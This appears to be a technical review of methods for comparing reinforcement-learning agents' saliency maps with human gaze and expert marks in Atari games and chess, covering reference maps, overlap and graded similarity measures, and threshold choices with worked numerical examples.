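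The usual substitute is a gaze-predicting network like that of Guo and colleagues, who trained it separately for each of their six games. It takes four consecutive frames in grey and gives every pixel a probability that a player would look there. On sessions left out of training, its maps had an average correlation of 0.562 with the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose design it follows, found large differences between games, from 0.453 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.683 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0.703 in Enduro. (Guo and colleagues list the figures for Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge the other way round, most likely because they swapped two columns.)

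Part of the reason the network's correlation is only 0.562 is that people vary in where they look. Suppose players in a given game position look at one ghost half the time and at another ghost the other half. The best possible prediction is two equal spots, but any single recording has only one, so even this prediction reaches a correlation of only about 0.71.

The more worrying error, which nobody has measured, is in the network's gaze predictions for agents' play. Guo and colleagues tested the network on frames from human play, then used it on frames from agents' play, including those just before an agent lost a life. These are the frames least like the training data. If the agent's map disagrees with the predicted gaze there, the agent may be ignoring something important, or the prediction may be wrong. One fairly easy check would be to have people play on from a few hundred of the agent's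 positions and compare their gaze with the prediction.

Mousavi and colleagues avoided the problem by having their assessors click on recordings of the agent's own games and using the clicks in place of eye positions. The assessors were not expert players, but each played the games first to learn them. They watched the recordings at five frames a second because faster playback was hard to follow.

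Clicks give a reference for exactly the frames the agent saw, without an eye tracker. But a click records an assessor's opinion about where to look, and the assessor is watching and does not have to act. The timing is also uncertain. At five frames a second, each frame lasts 200 milliseconds. If the video ran without stopping and the assessors took 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, a click would often be recorded on the frame after the one that prompted it.

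### What people use without looking at it

A gaze map shows only overt attention, where the eyes point at what the player is attending to. It misses covert attention, as when a player follows something at the edge of vision or keeps it in mind after looking away. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine with limited oxygen, people check the oxygen gauge only now and then, and remember roughly how much is left. In chess, strong players can look at an empty square between several pieces and take in the whole group.

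Guo and colleagues treat gaze as a sufficient but not a necessary sign that something matters. They are clearly right that it isn't necessary, but it may not be sufficient either, since a chess player who looks at an empty square may care only about the pieces around it.

Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, tried to measure how much of the visual information behind players' decisions gaze does not capture. They trained networks on Atari-HEAD to predict the player's next action in each of the 20 games, varying the input. Some networks received the whole frame, while others received only the area within about 6 degrees of the player's gaze, with the rest replaced by an average frame. Some also received gaze maps, or three earlier moments from the previous 2.25 seconds.

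They measured each loss in accuracy against what a network gains over always guessing the most common action. If that guess is right 40% of the time, the full network 80%, and the network without the periphery 65%, the loss is 15/40, or 37.5%. The median losses across games were:

| Information removed | Median loss |
|---|---|
| Everything outside the gaze area | 35% to 44% |
| Gaze maps | 2.1% to 2.8% |
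| Earlier moments | 1.5% to 15.5% |

The results are ranges because Krauss and Yairi made each removal several times, varying which other information was present. For earlier moments, they trust the high end more because it comes from networks that were not given the periphery. A network given the whole current frame can often infer what happened just before.

Krauss and Yairi conclude that decisions in Atari depend heavily on information beyond the current point of gaze. That seems right, but the area near the gaze is still far more informative for its size. A circle with a radius of 6 degrees covers only about 9% of the screen, yet the networks kept more than half of their advantage over guessing when everything outside it was removed. Krauss and Yairi did not run the opposite test, hiding the centre and keeping the periphery. The small loss from removing gaze maps also doesn't show that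 gaze is unimportant, because a network given the whole frame can often predict where the player would be looking.

A network can also predict an action from information the player didn't use. If an object outside the gaze area helps predict the action, the experiment can't show whether the player saw it peripherally, whether the player remembered it, or whether it merely tends to appear when people take that action.

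The results also varied with the situation. Krauss and Yairi grouped frames by how well each network predicted the player's action. In about a third of frames, the area around the gaze was nearly enough to predict the action. In another 23%, the networks given the whole frame assigned the player's actual action a probability of about 85%, and those without the periphery assigned it less than 40%. In one such frame, from Space Invaders, the player is looking at the aliens while the cannon sits under a shield. The player moves right to get a clear shot, but the networks without the cannon and shield in their input predict that the player will fire at once.

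A gaze map would be a reasonable reference for frames where the gaze area is enough, but a poor one for frames like this. The groups overlap a good deal, so they are only a rough guide, but someone comparing an agent with gaze could use them to choose frames or report results separately for each group.

### Maps inferred from people's actions

Krauss and Yairi (2025) tried to recover both covert and overt attention from the actions alone. One network takes the frame as input and selects which cells to keep on a 21-by-21 grid. A second network predicts the player's action from those cells. Most of the other cells are filled with information from an unrelated frame, so hiding something important makes the prediction worse. A limit on the number of cells prevents the first network from keeping everything. Once the networks have been trained on human play, the cells kept by the first network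 form the inferred attention map.

Krauss and Yairi obtained human maps for six Atari games and, separately, maps for agents playing the same games. For the analysis, they made the human maps just large enough to keep about 97% of the best prediction accuracy, with a minimum size of 4% of the grid. The resulting maps covered 4% to 8% of the grid, or roughly 18 to 34 cells.

To check the maps, they compared them with gaze. Since one frame's gaze shows so little, they combined the last 60 gaze positions, about three seconds of play, and gave older ones less weight:

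w(t) = 1.1 − 10^(t/2.95 − 1)

where t is the age of the gaze position in seconds. A current position has a weight of 1, one from 1.5 seconds ago has 0.78, and one from 2.95 seconds ago has 0.1. The formula follows an experiment on how long people can piece together a scrambled video. Krauss and Yairi then trained a network to predict the combined map, so this reference too is predicted gaze.

The alignment score divides the share of predicted gaze inside the inferred map by the share of the screen that the map covers. A map that covers 5% of the screen and contains 15% of the gaze scores 3, and a random map scores 1 on average. Maps from human play averaged 3.26 and maps from agents' play averaged 2.49, a statistically significant difference across the six games.

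This is decent evidence that the method picks up something particular to people. But the agents' maps exceed chance agreement with gaze by about two-thirds as much as the human maps do, even though no human player influenced the agents' actions. Most of the agreement probably arises because a few objects in the games matter to any player.

Some of the maps look like covert attention. In Enduro, players look at the distant road, and the inferred map adds their own car, which they must also keep track of. In Riverraid, however, the map also highlights scenery that has no effect on play, and Krauss and Yairi suspect they had too little data for such a varied game.

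They also tested whether the maps contain what an agent needs to play, by training new agents that saw only the selected 16% of the picture. Agents using the inferred maps scored 10% higher on average than agents that saw the whole picture, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agents that saw the same amount of the picture, chosen by predicted gaze, did about half as well as those that saw everything. Cutting the picture down this much is a harsh way to use gaze, but the result fits the view that gaze alone leaves out a lot.

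These maps have limits as a reference. Players often hold a key down, and the networks receive four frames at a time, so they can infer which key is pressed from how the player's character moves. A map may highlight the character for that reason alone. Krauss and Yairi also hid the score and other displays before training, so their maps cannot show whether players used them. They divided frames at random between training and testing, which Zhang and colleagues warn against because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a network can do well on a test frame by memorising its neighbour from training. The 2026 study kept blocks of neighbouring frames together.

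An inferred map shows what a network needs to imitate a person. Comparing it with an agent's saliency map therefore compares two networks, and the person influences the comparison only through the recorded actions.

### Choices for someone collecting marks

Expert marks are still the most direct way to find out what people think matters, and anyone studying a new game or agent may have to collect their own marks. The wording of the question probably matters most. "Which pieces would make this move fail if they disappeared?" suits a map like SARFA's, while "What do you need to keep an eye on here?" suits a map of how the agent values the whole position. If the question is only "What is important?", each annotator has to choose between these two meanings. Annotators should see the agent's move if they are to explain it, but not the agent's map, because it would influence their marks.

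The annotators also need to play well enough to understand the move. This is difficult when the agent is stronger than any person, because an expert may invent a sensible reason for a move that the agent played for a different reason. Puzzles with a provable answer reduce this risk, which is a good argument for Puri and colleagues' design even though it is narrow. For an ordinary Atari game, people who have practised for a few hours may well be enough.

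Three annotators give only a rough estimate of how many qualified players would mark a piece. If half of all qualified players would mark it, the share among three annotators has a standard error of 29 percentage points, and whether a majority of them marks it is close to chance. With 12 annotators, the standard error falls to 14 points. On a fixed budget, it may be better to have more annotators mark fewer positions, at least until it is clear how much they disagree.

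Marking whole objects is quick and makes annotators' answers easy to compare, but it leaves out empty places that matter, such as an escape square in chess or the gap in the wall in Breakout. Free-hand areas can include these, but people draw them with different margins. If one person outlines a 2-by-2-pixel ball exactly and another leaves a 1-pixel margin on every side, their areas are 4 and 16 pixels, and the intersection-over-union is only 0.25 even though both marked the same ball. In chess, annotators could mark squares, whether occupied or empty. In Atari games, they could click on objects and draw areas only for empty places.

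Whatever the format, each annotator's marks are worth publishing, not just the majority's. Other researchers can then weight each piece by the share of people who marked it, or measure how well one person agrees with the rest, which is the natural comparison for an agent's score. Having annotators mark a few positions twice, some days apart, would also help to separate real disagreement from carelessness. If people often change their own marks, a difference between two annotators is much weaker evidence that they really disagree.

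## Measuring agreement between the two maps

To measure how well an agent's saliency map agrees with a human reference for the same frame, researchers can count the pieces or pixels that two marked regions share, or compare graded maps directly. The choice of measure matters because the same map can score as close to the human one on one measure and worse than a uniform map on another.

### Counting shared pieces

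Suppose a chess position has 20 pieces. Experts mark 4 of them, the agent's region contains 6, and 3 pieces are in both. If S is the agent's region and R is the reference region, then S ∩ R is the set of pieces in both (3), S ∪ R is the set in at least one (4 + 6 − 3 = 7), and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The four usual measures are:

IoU = |S ∩ R| / |S ∪ R| = 3/7 = 0.43

Dice = 2|S ∩ R| / (|S| + |R|) = 6/10 = 0.60

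Precision = |S ∩ R| / |S| = 3/6 = 0.50

Recall = |S ∩ R| / |R| = 3/4 = 0.75

Dice contains the same information as IoU, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For a single position, the two always rank agents in the same order, and Dice is higher unless both are 0 or 1. A Dice of 0.60 therefore indicates about the same agreement as an IoU of 0.43. The rankings can differ only when researchers average over positions. An agent that matches the experts perfectly in one position and misses completely in another averages 0.50 on both measures. An agent with an IoU of 0.45 in both positions averages 0.45 on IoU and 0.62 on Dice, so it ranks below the first agent on IoU but above it on Dice.

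None of the four measures counts the 13 pieces that both the experts and the agent left out. Plain accuracy counts them and gives (3 + 13)/20 = 0.80. On an Atari screen, accuracy would be badly misleading because nearly everything is background that neither map marks. Two maps that each mark a different 5-by-5-pixel region, with no overlap, still agree on 99.3% of an 84-by-84 screen. Although the formulas for the four measures don't include the total number of pieces on the board, that number affects how much overlap to expect by chance, so it matters for interpreting the scores.

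With so few marked pieces, the score for one position is also very coarse. If the agent's region included the marked piece it missed in place of one irrelevant piece, the IoU would rise from 0.43 to 0.67.

### Reading precision and recall together

IoU combines two kinds of error, as the identity 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1 shows. If the experts again mark 4 pieces, an agent whose region consists of 2 of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. An agent whose region contains all 4 plus 4 others has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both have an IoU of 0.5, although the first uses part of the human region and the second uses all of it and more (assuming that the maps are faithful). To follow up on the first agent, a researcher could remove the two pieces it seems to ignore and see whether its move changes. For the second, a researcher would want to examine the four extra pieces.

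Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, use this distinction to sort a program's decisions. They call precision "saliency coverage" and recall "ground truth coverage", and they also record whether the program's answer was right. Working with image classifiers and programs that rate beer reviews, they identified eight recurring patterns:

| Overlap with the human region | Program is right | Program is wrong |
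|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Low precision, high recall | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Among the correct answers, one classifier recognised a tractor mainly from its tyre (sufficient subset), another recognised a streetcar from the car and the tracks (context dependent), and a third recognised a snowmobile from a helmet (sufficient context). Among the wrong answers, one classifier labelled a shopping cart as a whippet because two whippets were sitting in the cart and their faces dominated the classifier's map (insufficient subset). Another answered "church" for a picture labelled "moped" that had a church in the background (distractor). A third mistook a trailer truck for a harvester, apparently because of the field next to the truck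 (context confusion).

Some patterns reflect the labels more than the program. In one confuser, the map covered the right vehicle, but the label was "moped" and the program answered "motor scooter". The name "human aligned" also implies more than an overlap score can show.

Sorting decisions this way can still be useful. Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist looking at a program that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. In many of the low-IoU images, the program had relied on the surrounding skin, or on artefacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign images. It had classified many of these images correctly, so a count of right and wrong answers would not have revealed the problem. The dermatologist had been fairly impressed by the human-aligned cases, but decided after seeing the low-IoU ones that the program should be discarded. This was only one session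 with one expert.

To use the eight patterns for a game, a researcher must know whether the agent's action was right. Chess puzzles have known solutions, but in Atari several actions are often equally good, and a mistake may not lead to a lost life until seconds later. The researcher would therefore need a substitute, such as a much stronger agent's action values. A Breakout agent that saved the ball while its map highlighted only the displayed score would then be classified as "sufficient context".

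The categories also overlap. If experts mark ten pieces and the agent's region consists of just one of them, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.1 and its IoU is 0.1. When the agent is right, this case counts as both sufficient subset and sufficient context, even though the agent used nothing outside the human region. Requiring both low precision and low recall for the bottom row would fix this. The chess example, at 0.50 and 0.75, doesn't clearly belong to any row until the researcher decides what counts as high.

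Precision shouldn't be used alone, because a smaller region can raise it. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called Compact IoU to stop large highlighted areas from inflating the scores of image classifiers. It divides the overlap by the area of the program's region alone, so it is the same as precision. Ordinary IoU already penalises oversized regions, while Compact IoU gives a perfect score to a map that marks only a single correct pixel. In maps of individual concepts, the paper's model beat an older one on Compact IoU, 44.6% to 39.3%, but lost on ordinary IoU, 16.2% to 17.1%.

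### Small objects and near misses

The same shift in position lowers the overlap score more for a small object than for a large one. If a 5-by-5-pixel box shifts by one pixel diagonally, 16 pixels still overlap and the union is 34, so the IoU is 0.47. The same shift leaves a 20-by-20 box with an IoU of 361/439, or 0.82. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives similar figures for programs that find objects in aerial photographs. There, a diagonal shift of four pixels cuts the IoU of a 6-by-6 box to 0.06 and that of a 36-by-36 box to 0.65.

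Important objects in Atari games are often tiny, and neither map is precise. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the Atari-HEAD gaze data, report an average eye-tracking error of 2.94 pixels. A vertical error of three pixels would lower the IoU of a perfectly placed 5-by-5 box to 0.25, but would lower the IoU of a 20-by-20 box only to 0.74. An agent could therefore appear to agree less with people in games with small objects only because the measurement error is large compared with the objects.

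When a frame contains both large and small objects, the large ones can dominate the IoU. Suppose people mark a paddle of 64 pixels and a ball of 4. A map that covers the paddle exactly and misses the ball has an IoU of 64/68, or 0.94. One that covers the ball exactly and misses the paddle has an IoU of 4/68, or 0.06. Yet the ball matters at least as much as the paddle for deciding where to move. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), which deals mostly with medical images, warns that large structures completely dominate measures of this kind. Counting objects instead of pixels would give both maps the same recall, 1 out of 2.

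IoU also treats all misses alike. It is 0 for every pair of regions that don't overlap, whether the agent's region is one pixel from the ball or on the other side of the screen. Rezatofighi et al., in *Generalized Intersection over Union*, address this by subtracting a penalty for empty space. If C is the smallest box that contains both regions, then

GIoU = IoU − (|C| − |S ∪ R|) / |C|

Two 5-by-5-pixel boxes side by side with a one-pixel gap score −0.09 because 5 of the 55 pixels in the smallest box enclosing them are empty. With a 40-pixel gap, they score −0.80.

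Wang and colleagues replace overlap with a measure based on distance. For two boxes of the same size, it reduces to exp(−d/c), where d is the distance between their centres and c is a constant they set to the average object size in their data, 12.8 pixels. A one-pixel diagonal shift then scores 0.90 and a four-pixel diagonal shift 0.64, whatever the size of the boxes. This measure suits a Breakout ball much better than overlap does, but a researcher would have to choose c for each game, and too large a value would give high scores to poor localisation.

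Another option is to measure whether the program found each object, rather than how well it matched the object's outline. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, advises this approach, called object detection, for structures only a few pixels wide. This seems right for most Atari objects, since the outline of the ball, for example, doesn't matter when comparing an agent with a person. IoU isn't a good guide to outlines anyway. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows that five predictions with very different shapes can receive the same score.

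### Measures for graded maps

Turning a map into a region discards the difference between a pixel just above the cut-off and one far above it. Graded measures keep more of this information. In the formulas below, P is the agent's map and Q is the human map, each scaled so that its values sum to 1, and i indexes the pixels or cells.

The simplest measure is the pointing game, which is the share of frames in which the highest point of the agent's map falls inside the human region. The rest of the map doesn't affect the score, even if it has a second peak of almost the same height on an irrelevant object, so the results can be very different from IoU. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied both measures to image classifiers. On security X-rays, one gradient-based method scored 0.70 on the pointing game and 0.12 on IoU. On photographs of everyday objects, the same method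 scored 0.22 and 0.50. The X-ray scores probably differ because a forbidden item takes up little of the image, so a broad highlight can peak on the item and still have a low IoU. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.09 to 0.85, depending on the saliency method and the classifier.

The share of saliency mass inside the region adds up the agent's map over the human region:

M = Σ Pᵢ over all i in R

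This measure is a graded version of precision and has the same weakness, because a map concentrated on a single marked piece scores a perfect 1 even if it misses the others. Krauss and Yairi's alignment score instead starts from the share of gaze that falls inside the map.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures agreement across every possible cut-off on the agent's map. The researcher lowers the cut-off step by step and plots the share of locations where people looked that are above it against the share of other locations above it. The area under the curve is the probability that the agent's map gives a higher value to a random looked-at location than to a random other location, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5. A variant called shuffled ROC area takes the other locations from places where people looked in different frames, which discounts general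 habits such as looking at the centre.

The ROC area depends only on the order of the values. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, point out that low values spread over places nobody looked at therefore reduce it very little. The ROC area also tends to be high when people look at only a small part of the screen, since most of the other locations are easy to rule out. On the same test data, the gaze-predicting network of Guo and colleagues had a ROC area of 0.968 but a correlation of only 0.562.

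Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the agent's map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the N recorded gaze positions g:

NSS = (1/N) Σ (P(g) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the original mean and standard deviation. A score of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 means that people looked at places one standard deviation above the map's average. Widespread haze lowers the score here, because it makes the looked-at places stand out less. NSS doesn't exist for a completely flat map, whose standard deviation is zero. Nikulin and colleagues left out frames where a measure was undefined, which is hard to avoid, but it would flatter an agent whose map was often flat. The number of dropped frames should appear next to the score.

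Pearson's correlation coefficient (CC) measures how closely the two maps rise and fall together:

CC = Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)(Qᵢ − Q̄) / √( Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)² × Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)² )

where P̄ and Q̄ are the average values. It runs from −1 to 1 and penalises extra and missing highlights equally. Adding a constant to the whole map, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes nothing.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which SARFA uses to compare probabilities of moves, can also compare maps:

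KL = Σ Qᵢ ln( ε + Qᵢ / (ε + Pᵢ) )

A score of 0 means the maps are identical, and higher scores mean worse agreement. The tiny number ε, called a regulariser, prevents division by zero. Each term is weighted by Qᵢ, so only places where people looked count directly. The penalty is severe where people looked but the agent's map is close to zero.

None of these measures accounts for the distance between highlights. The earth mover's distance does, by finding the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn the agent's map into the human map. It penalises small localisation errors only lightly, but Bylinskii and colleagues note that it favours hedging. If players divide their gaze equally among four ghosts at the corners of a square, a map that highlights only the empty middle scores 0.71 side lengths, while one that highlights a single ghost scores 0.85, which is worse because lower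 scores mean closer agreement.

### Two agents in four cells

A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. A screen is divided into four cells, and the human map is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), meaning people spent 70% of their looking time on the first cell and 30% on the second. Agent A's map is (0.35, 0.15, 0.5, 0). Half of its total is on the two cells people looked at, split in the same proportions, and the other half is on the third cell, which people ignored. Agent B's map has everything on the first cell, so it is (1, 0, 0, 0).

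| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit | B |
| Share of mass in cells 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| ROC area | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| NSS | 0.21 | 1.04 | B |
| CC | 0.18 | 0.90 | B |
| KL (lower is better) | 0.69 | 10.2 | A |

The first step in computing CC is to subtract the average, 0.25, from every value. The human map becomes (0.45, 0.05, −0.25, −0.25) and A's becomes (0.10, −0.10, 0.25, −0.25). Multiplying the maps cell by cell and adding the products gives 0.04, because the large mismatch in the third cell cancels the agreement in the fourth. Dividing by √(0.33 × 0.145) gives A a CC of 0.18. For B, the same steps give 0.45 / √(0.33 × 0.75), or 0.90.

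For KL, A has exactly half the human value in both cells that people looked at, so the sum is 0.7 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 2 = 0.69. The other two cells contribute nothing because people never looked there. B has a value of 1 in the first cell, so the term is 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.25, slightly below the 0 that a perfect match would give. B is zero in the second cell, where people spent 30% of their time. With ε = 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, that term is 0.3 × ln(0.3 / (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶)), or about 10.45, and the total is 10.2.

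Almost all of B's bad score therefore depends on ε. The value 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ is a default in MATLAB, a mathematics program, and is unrelated to attention. It is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that a computer stores in its usual format. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, which Zhang and colleagues used when training their gaze-predicting network, B would score 6.3. Light smoothing makes an even bigger difference. If B's map were (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), its KL would fall from 10.2 to 0.79, close to A's, while its CC would stay at exactly 0.90.

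The order of the two maps in the formula also matters. Swapping P and Q makes the measure penalize highlights where people did not look, and the scores become 17.3 for A and 0.36 for B. A paper that reports a KL divergence needs to state the direction, the value of ε and any smoothing, or readers cannot interpret the number.

The same reversal occurs with real gaze. Zhang and colleagues tested two simple predictors of where people look in 20 Atari games, one based on motion between frames and the other on eye-catching colour, brightness and edges. In Breakout, the motion map had a CC of 0.206 and the other map had −0.005. But the motion map's KL was 13.1, far worse than the other map's 4.4 and worse even than the 6.1 of a random prediction. Motion did better on CC and worse on KL in all 20 games. This is probably because a motion map is zero wherever nothing moves, so KL penalises it heavily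 when people look at anything stationary, while the other map has some value almost everywhere. A researcher who reported only KL would wrongly conclude that motion is useless for predicting gaze in Atari.

Bylinskii and colleagues measured this sensitivity on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. They set a random quarter of the human map's above-average pixels to zero and compared the damaged map with the original. They expressed each loss in score as a share of the distance between the best achievable score and the score of a uniform map. The loss was 15% for CC, 17% for ROC area, 19% for NSS and 122% for KL. Under KL, the damaged map therefore scored worse than a uniform map, which contains no information.

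### Why Guo and colleagues report both CC and KL

Because gaze misses covert attention, Guo and colleagues did not want to penalise an agent for attending to more than the gaze map shows. CC does penalise this, so they added KL, which rises mainly when the agent fails to attend to something people looked at.

Seaquest shows why this is reasonable. Suppose the third cell in the example contains the oxygen gauge. Agent A may have good reason to attend to it, and human players may be keeping track of it too, but A's CC is only 0.18. KL penalizes A much less, at 0.69, but it penalizes B heavily for ignoring something that people spent 30% of their time looking at.

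KL still penalizes extra attention mildly. Each map adds up to 1, so any weight an agent's map puts on the gauge is taken from the cells people looked at. If an agent follows the human proportions but puts only a share s of its map on those cells, its KL is ln(1/s), which is 0.69 for a half and 2.30 for a tenth. A rising KL can therefore reflect extra attention as well as missed objects. Recall has no such penalty, so a map that marks the whole screen has perfect recall. Recall is easier to interpret if the researcher fixes the size of the agent's region.

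Reporting both CC and KL is still a good idea because they fail in different ways. Low values of both suggest that the agent attends to what people look at and also to other things. High values of both suggest that it attends to the main object but misses a lesser one, or merely that its map contains zeros. Smoothing the map slightly and recomputing KL would usually show which of these two explanations is right.

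Adding more measures from the same family helps less. When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked programs that predict gaze on photographs, the rankings by CC, NSS, ROC area and earth mover's distance correlated strongly with one another, while the ranking by KL was among the most different. In the four-cell example, NSS is CC multiplied by 1.15 for both agents. If four measures from this family all favour the same agent, they are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence.

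The form of a map can affect its score as much as the agent behind it. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) derived a separate map for each measure from the same program's gaze predictions. The program's CC was 0.81 with the map designed for CC and KL, and 0.54 with the map designed for ROC area. Agents' maps have the same problem. Greydanus and colleagues' blur score squares the change in the agent's output. Taking the score's square root would change CC, NSS and KL but not ROC area or the pointing game, and there is no strong reason to prefer the squared version for a comparison with gaze. If two methods differ in CC but not in ROC area, the difference may come from a scaling choice like this one.

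| Measure | Question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| IoU or Dice | How similar are the two regions overall? | Whether the errors are extra or missing parts; how far apart separate regions are |
| Precision | How much of the agent's region did people mark? | Marked parts that the agent ignores |
| Recall | How much of what people marked is in the agent's region? | Extra parts in the agent's region |
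| Pointing game | Is the agent's highest point on something people marked? | Everything except the peak |
| Share of saliency mass | How much of the agent's graded map lies inside the human region? | Marked parts that the agent ignores |
| ROC area | Does the agent's map rank looked-at places above others? | Faint extra highlights; the size of differences |
| NSS | How much do looked-at places stand out in the agent's map? | A missed place, if the map is strong at the others |
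| CC | Do the two graded maps rise and fall together? | Whether the errors are extra or missing highlights |
| KL divergence | Does the agent's map leave out places where people looked? | Much of the extra attention elsewhere |
| Earth mover's distance | How far would the agent's highlights have to move to match? | A highlight on empty space between the right places |

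## Choosing a threshold

Intersection-over-union (IoU) compares two sets of pixels, but a saliency map gives every pixel a number, and on most maps nearly all the numbers are above zero. To compute an IoU, a researcher must first choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as part of the agent's region. Precision and recall also require a threshold, while graded measures such as correlation do not. A gaze map is graded too, so computing an IoU between it and an agent's map requires a second threshold for the gaze map.

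### The rules in use

Suppose a map of a Breakout frame finds the ball perfectly. The frame is 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all. The ball takes up 25 of them and is the whole human region. The map gives those 25 pixels a value of 1. Half of the background has a faint haze of values close to 0.12, and the rest is 0. Common rules turn this one map into very different regions:

| Rule | Pixels kept | IoU |
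|---|---|---|
| At least half of the maximum | 25 | 1.00 |
| At least a tenth of the maximum | 3,541 | 0.007 |
| Top 10% of pixels | 706 | 0.035 |
| Top 1% of pixels | 71 | 0.35 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 25 | 1.00 |
| Otsu's method | 3,541 | 0.007 |
| Same size as the human region | 25 | 1.00 |

The simplest rule sets the threshold at a fixed fraction of the map's maximum value. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, list fractions of 0.2 and 0.15 in earlier work that used an image classifier's heatmap to find objects in photographs. That task, like a game comparison, turns maps into regions. In Atari, *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets human attention values below 0.1 to zero before using them to guide an agent. A fraction of the maximum depends heavily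 on the single pixel with the highest value. If a stray pixel in the Breakout map had a value of 3, half of the maximum would be 1.5 and the region would no longer include the ball.

Keeping a top percentage, or the top k items, fixes the region's size instead. This suits chess pieces, but it keeps the same amount whether the map has one sharp peak or highlights half the board. Code that keeps every pixel at or above the 90th percentile also fails when more than 90% of the map is exactly zero, because the percentile is then zero and the region becomes the whole frame.

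A cut-off of one standard deviation above the mean lets the size of the selected region vary between frames. In the Breakout map, the cut-off is 0.145, only just above the background haze. On a noisy map whose values follow a bell curve, it keeps about 16% of the image, or about 1,100 pixels.

Otsu's method tries every cut-off and picks the one that best splits the values into two groups. It maximises

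B = p₁p₂(m₁ − m₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average values. Separating the ball from everything else gives 0.0035 × 0.9965 × 0.94², or 0.0031. Separating the haze and ball from the empty background gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.126², or 0.0040, so Otsu's method chooses that split. It works well when the object fills a good part of the picture, but a Breakout ball is so small that a faint haze can outweigh it.

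A researcher could also uncover pixels, most important first, until the agent picks its original action. Boggust and colleagues did something similar with beer reviews, adding words until the program made its original prediction with 85% confidence. This method has the advantage of basing the threshold on the agent's behavior. But Breakout has only four actions, so an agent may well pick the original one when the screen is still almost blank.

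### The ceiling that size imposes

The overlap of two regions can't be larger than the smaller region, and their combined area can't be smaller than the larger one. For an agent's region S and a human region R, this means

IoU ≤ min(|S|, |R|) / max(|S|, |R|)

The two percentage rows in the table are at this ceiling. The top 10% of the frame is 706 pixels, so a region that contains the whole ball scores at most 25/706, or 0.035. With the top 1%, the limit is 25/71, or 0.35. A reader who saw an IoU of 0.03 under the 10% rule would probably conclude that the agent ignores the ball, even though that score is close to the maximum. A perfect score is possible only if the rule keeps exactly 25 pixels, about 0.35% of the frame.

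The ceiling affects how to read the attention scores of the robot models in VLA-Trace. Shi and colleagues average the attention from the action to each patch of the camera image, keep the patches at or above the 90th percentile, and compute their IoU with a simulator mask (IoU₉₀). The kept patches therefore cover about a tenth of the image, whatever the size of the mask. If the robot and the task's objects together filled 30% of the image, the IoU could not exceed 0.33, and the observed 0.223 for π0.5 would be two-thirds of the maximum. If the objects alone filled 4%, the ceiling would be 0.40.

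Both models scored higher when the mask included the robot. Shi and colleagues infer that attention covers the whole area where the robot and object interact. They may be right, but enlarging a small mask would raise the score somewhat even for a randomly placed region. Knowing the mask sizes would help separate the two effects. Shi and colleagues advise treating the IoU as a conservative measure because it depends on the masks and the patch size.

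Matching the average size of the human regions only partly solves the problem. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) compared the words that mattered to language models with words people had highlighted. They kept as many words as people highlighted on average, which was 19% of the text in one dataset and 26% in the other. The resulting IoUs were between 0.23 and 0.28. In the first dataset, the standard deviation of the highlighted share was 19 percentage points, so many highlights were much longer or shorter than average. At 19%, the rule keeps about four words of a 20-word text. The IoU can't exceed 0.25 if the person highlighted one word, or 0.50 if the person highlighted eight.

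### Two agents that swap places

A threshold can also change which agent looks more human. Suppose Agent A's map is the earlier chess map, which ranks the experts' four marked pieces first, second, third and eighth, while Agent B's map ranks them second through fifth. A captures more of the marked pieces when the threshold keeps the top three pieces, but B captures more when it keeps the top five.

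| Pieces kept | Agent A's IoU | Agent B's IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 4 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 5 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 8 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

When the threshold keeps three pieces, A agrees with the experts nearly twice as well as B, but when it keeps five, B is well ahead. Both results are correct, because the pieces A ranks highest are all ones the experts marked, while B includes the full marked set sooner but ranks an unmarked piece at the top. IoU at a single threshold shows only one of these facts.

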